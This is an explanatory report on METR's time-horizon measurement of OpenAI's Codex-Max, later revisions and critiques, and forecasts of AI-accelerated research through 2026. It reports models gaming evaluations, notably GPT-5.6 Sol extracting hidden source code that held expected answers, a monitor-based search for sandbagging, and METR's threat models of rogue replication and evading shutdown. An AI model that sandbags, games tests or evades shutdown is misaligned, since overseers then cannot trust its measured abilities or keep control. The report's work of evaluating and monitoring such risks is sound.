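METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed attempts by an earlier version of the model. Some had ambiguous instructions, and some required tools the agent did not have. Excluding these tasks seems fair, but because METR had looked only at failures, the correction could only raise the result. It also raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

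The most surprising result is the one for Codex, because OpenAI had tuned the model for that scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its loop. METR suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working than METR's tasks required. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple one. METR called these findings preliminary. The estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes is for Codex-Max with METR's own software, and people using the model in Codex may have had a different experience.

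METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. Results improved only modestly after the first 5 million tokens, so a much longer run would probably not have raised the score much, at least on these tasks.

METR also checked whether its tasks were hard enough to measure a better model. It calculated a time horizon of about 10 hours for a hypothetical agent that matched, on each task, whichever model did best on it. This estimate is too generous because it selects each model's lucky results after the fact, but it suggests that Codex-Max was still below the longest time horizon the tasks could measure.

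### Two long projects and the search for sandbagging

METR also set two projects that it thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game written to a specification. People scored the results. The final version of Codex-Max tried each project twice, and an early version tried each three times. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, although one stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5's.

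Given the main result, these failures are expected. The illustrative curve gives a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six. Attempts at the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so ten failures are even more likely than that.

A low score could also mean that the model was holding back. Apollo Research had seen more strategic sandbagging from Codex-Max than from GPT-5 on some tasks, and METR thought the model could easily recognise a METR test. METR therefore examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible. Thirty-one came from AI research tasks, and the rest from scenarios designed to tempt a model into harmful or deceptive behaviour.

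A monitor flagged seven transcripts for sandbagging, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR found some odd language in the reasoning, such as "code illusions", but no sign that the model had considered underperforming.

The search was limited because METR had not read the reasoning behind most of the attempts that produced the time horizon. METR gave more weight to the result's agreement with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the amount of training compute. The comparison with OpenAI's expectations depends on the company's unverified assurances. The benchmark scores are better support, although a model that underperformed on every test would also look consistent.

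### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The new set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The new task set raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR also moved to different testing software, but found that this had little effect. It concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. When METR measured Codex-Max again in February, its time horizon also rose.

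| Date of the Codex-Max figure | Tasks | GPT-5 | Codex-Max | Lead of Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 170 | 137 min | 162 min | 18% |
| January 2026 | 170 | 138 min | 173 min | 25% |
| February 2026 | 228 | 214 min | 237 min | 11% |

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For strong models, the curve therefore crossed 50% at longer tasks than it should have. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

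*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes a copy of METR's leaderboard, which gives the current figure for Codex-Max as 223.7 minutes, or about 3 hours 44 minutes. The same table gives 137.3 minutes for GPT-5, but that result is from the old tasks. Comparing the two figures would give Codex-Max a lead of 63%, while METR's like-for-like results put the lead between 11% and 25%.

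The new value is well inside the interval METR gave in November. It is the better estimate because it comes from more tasks and a corrected method, but comparing Codex-Max with another model requires figures from the same set.

### Criticism of the method

METR tried other kinds of curve in a review in March. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. This is because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve becomes shallower to fit these failures. The largest effects were on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from Anthropic that was close to the limit of the test.

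The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When it tried to correct for this, 50% time horizons barely changed for models released before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a few days after Codex-Max. The choice of tasks remained the largest source of uncertainty.

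In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

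This mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the 50% figure for Codex-Max probably needs little change. Its 80% figure of about 30 minutes is less certain because it was at the edge of the flat stretch, where a small difference in ability can move the time horizon by many minutes. The rise from GPT-5's 26 minutes is therefore very weak evidence of better reliability.

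Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't show that an agent becomes less likely to go wrong as it gets further into a task, which some analysts had concluded from them. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the risk of a mistake per minute is higher in the hard ones but constant within each task. The agent soon fails at most of the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Success then falls more slowly with length than a single constant risk would predict, although the agent never becomes more reliable during a task. A curve with β below 1 fits a falling, constant or rising risk, and one with β of exactly 1 fits a constant or rising risk. The illustrative curve for Codex-Max has a β of 0.82.

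Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. In METR's older data, they suggested that the five strongest models' risk of failure rises during a task, but this inference assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on two smaller open models and found that it failed. When one of them had to complete 96 steps instead of 48, its accuracy on the first 48 fell by about 31 percentage points. About half the drop came from the longer lists it had to consult. These exercises were artificial and far simpler than METR's tasks, but they show why METR's data cannot settle whether Codex-Max became more or less reliable during a long run.

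### What a time horizon does not mean

METR warns against several common misreadings, such as taking a time horizon to be how long an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, while METR's kind of curve would predict about 60%. Running the agent again after a failure will therefore often not help.

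METR's task times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A programmer who already knows the code could often do the same job faster, so a task that METR rates at two hours may take them less time.

METR's tasks are also neater than most real work. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right, and they seldom require dealing with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

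## What the estimate meant for forecasts of automated AI research

METR tested Codex-Max to find out whether OpenAI might soon build a model that could automate AI research or escape human control. In November 2025 METR concluded that the risk over the next six months was low. That period has passed, so readers can now check most of the argument.

### METR's argument

METR considered two developments that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One was AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without it, or that set off a runaway acceleration in some other way. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets hold of money and computers, runs itself on them and evades attempts to shut it down. Either could happen inside OpenAI before a release, so METR tried to set an upper limit on what the company might develop next. The argument went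 like this:

1. Codex-Max was on trend.
2. If the trend held, OpenAI's models would stay below a time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months, even on pessimistic assumptions.
3. Agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks, so even a 20-hour time horizon would overstate their usefulness.
4. Making researchers ten times faster, or surviving as a rogue agent, would take much more ability than that.
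5. The risk was therefore low, unless an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

METR gave no probability for such a break and said it could not rule one out. Still, its argument was easier to test than the one in its GPT-5 report, which covered only further improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR admitted that this definition was somewhat circular and replaced it with a period of calendar time.

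### The extrapolation

METR resampled its test data many times. For each sample, it estimated Codex-Max's time horizon and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. It then dated the Codex-Max result 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and projected the growth forward from there. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

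This was a cautious bound. Reaching it from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would take about 2.3 doublings in about seven months (five months to April plus the 60-day allowance). That is one doubling every three months, faster than METR had seen over any long period. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and used that figure in its argument. It had chosen the 60 days before OpenAI told it anything about internal models. OpenAI later supplied confidential information that, in METR's view, justified the 20-hour limit, but outsiders can't check this.

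The percentile covers only uncertainty within the model, and METR had been making forward projections for just eight months. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), gives the method some support. It added the uncertainty in human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months, or about eight months if they double every seven.

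METR also said that a model at the limit would have less than an even chance of rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or of writing an efficient program for perfect play in ultimate tic-tac-toe. Its 80% time horizon would probably be about a quarter of its 50% time horizon, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long jobs such as building an expert AI for a new board game.

### From benchmark scores to faster research

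METR bases its case for premise 4 on the time it takes to check code. If reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code takes more than 10% of the time an engineer would have needed to write it, the engineer can't become ten times faster. A tenfold gain therefore requires engineers to trust most of the code without studying it.

This argument is convincing for work that people review, but it leaves out smaller accelerations. A company whose researchers became five times faster would be well below METR's threshold and could still get far ahead of its competitors and of its own safety work. Six months later, in May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic, another leading AI company, for much the same gap, because the report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

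For premise 3, METR pointed out that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It also cited its early 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. The best models at the time had time horizons of about an hour.

In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval still included no effect. Many developers had also refused to do some of their tasks without AI, which probably made the estimated speedup too low. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. There was still a gap between benchmark results and real work, but the first trial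 no longer gave a good estimate of its size.

OpenAI gave a much more positive figure when it launched Codex-Max, saying that its engineers had shipped about 70% more pull requests (proposed code changes) since they started using Codex. This is decent evidence that the engineers found the agent useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. Agents make it easy to split a job into several small changes, or to make changes that nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI also gave no comparison group, so the figure may include the effects of new staff, deadlines or other tools. Even if 70% more pull requests meant 70% more research, the speedup would be a factor of 1.7, far below ten.

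Anthropic later reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. This number is more dramatic but has the same weakness, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says it "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implied that coding agents had made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

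### How forecasters read the result

The result for Codex-Max fell between the trend since 2019, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the more recent trend, in which they doubled about every four months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. METR's confidence interval was wide enough to fit both trends, so the result did not show which was right.

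One small gain between two models is weak evidence about the trend, because companies don't release models at even intervals. An 18% gain over GPT-5 in about three and a half months would mean a doubling time of roughly 14 months, which some people might have taken as a sign of a slowdown.

The result counted more clearly against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Codex-Max's was about 30 minutes, an eighth of that. GPT-5.2, released in December, reached only 55 minutes, on METR's newer tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*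 and that his own forecast had moved to around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model, based on one by Kokotajlo's group, that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

OpenAI had set more ambitious goals in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are compatible with METR's conclusion because both dates fall after the six months it covered. Building an automated intern is also a much less demanding goal than making every researcher ten times faster.

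### Whether the bound held

A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 9 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, or about 22 hours if it doubles every four. The table lists METR's measurements and their publication dates.

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (later 3 h 44 min on the newer tasks) |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 h |
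| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 h, or 13 h with cheating counted as success |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | May 2026 | above 16 h, too long to measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h, depending on how METR treated cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week, on a new set of tasks |

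The April bound held for OpenAI's models. According to the figures in Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, GPT-5.4 was far below 13 hours 25 minutes, and still just below it with cheating counted. GPT-5.4 was also on trend. Starting from Codex-Max's 3 hours 44 minutes on the newer tasks, the two doubling rates predict between 5.3 and 6.8 hours for March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. This check is incomplete because METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that spring, and had meant its bound to cover unreleased models as well.

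The bound looks less accurate when applied to the field as a whole. On 8 May, within the forecast's six months, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably. The bound was 13 hours 25 minutes, but METR had calculated it using its old tasks, and Codex-Max's time horizon was 38% longer on the new ones. Raising the bound by the same proportion gives about 18.5 hours, and nobody can tell from METR's data whether Mythos Preview exceeded that. METR's forecast was about OpenAI, so a strong model from Anthropic doesn't refute it, but it does show that a reassuring forecast for one company may not apply to its competitors.

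In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR early that year, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the field's longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. By March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

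In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cast more doubt on METR's method than on its forecast. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 if they were excluded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. Counting them as successes instead of failures changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 1.4 for Codex-Max. METR (2026) considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. Its main measurement could no longer support that conclusion, as it had in the Codex-Max report seven months earlier, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

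METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a week-long time horizon is at Cotra's 80th percentile and well above what even the four-month trend predicted from Codex-Max. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

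The models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of its own researchers' job, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results support METR's premise that automatically scored benchmarks overstate how much of a researcher's job an agent can do.

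Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to make a stronger version of the same point. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated that the *AI 2027* forecast was more than 110 times too high for both companies. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons instead of measuring them directly, but the method is unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold difference. OpenAI's figures run to October 2026, just after the date it had set for its research intern.

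### Progress at Anthropic

Time horizons are an indirect way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. In autumn 2026, METR tried a more direct method, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

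Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3.

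Twice as fast sounds far from the tenfold threshold of 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. The threshold was about how fast researchers work, and the new estimate is about how fast models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, converted one into the other:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
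2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings the figure to perhaps 10 times.

If Cotra is right, Anthropic had reached roughly the level that METR had treated as dangerous in November 2025, even though its models still did poorly at tasks requiring judgement. METR's forecast for the following six months could still have been correct, but premise 4 would look much weaker, because METR had expected a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering.

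Each step of the conversion adds uncertainty, and squaring magnifies any error in the first step. If algorithms improved only 1.5 times as fast, the second step would give 2.25 times instead of 4 to 9. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR had found earlier that people are bad at making such estimates.

The starting figure of two is also open to dispute. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic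 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge whether the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence.

People drew very different conclusions from the estimate. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, with each gain speeding up the next, implied superintelligence within a year, much sooner than the *AI 2027* team and most other outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and was surprised that METR's staff had not expected it. Outside METR, Greenblatt had also expected little acceleration, with a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Two weeks later, Naam thought the *AI 2027* scenario was wildly optimistic about AI's abilities. Mowshowitz and Naam could both be partly right, since Mowshowitz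 was looking at the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks and Naam at the length of the messy jobs that agents complete in practice. Which of these matters more depends on how much of AI research can be turned into problems with checkable answers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
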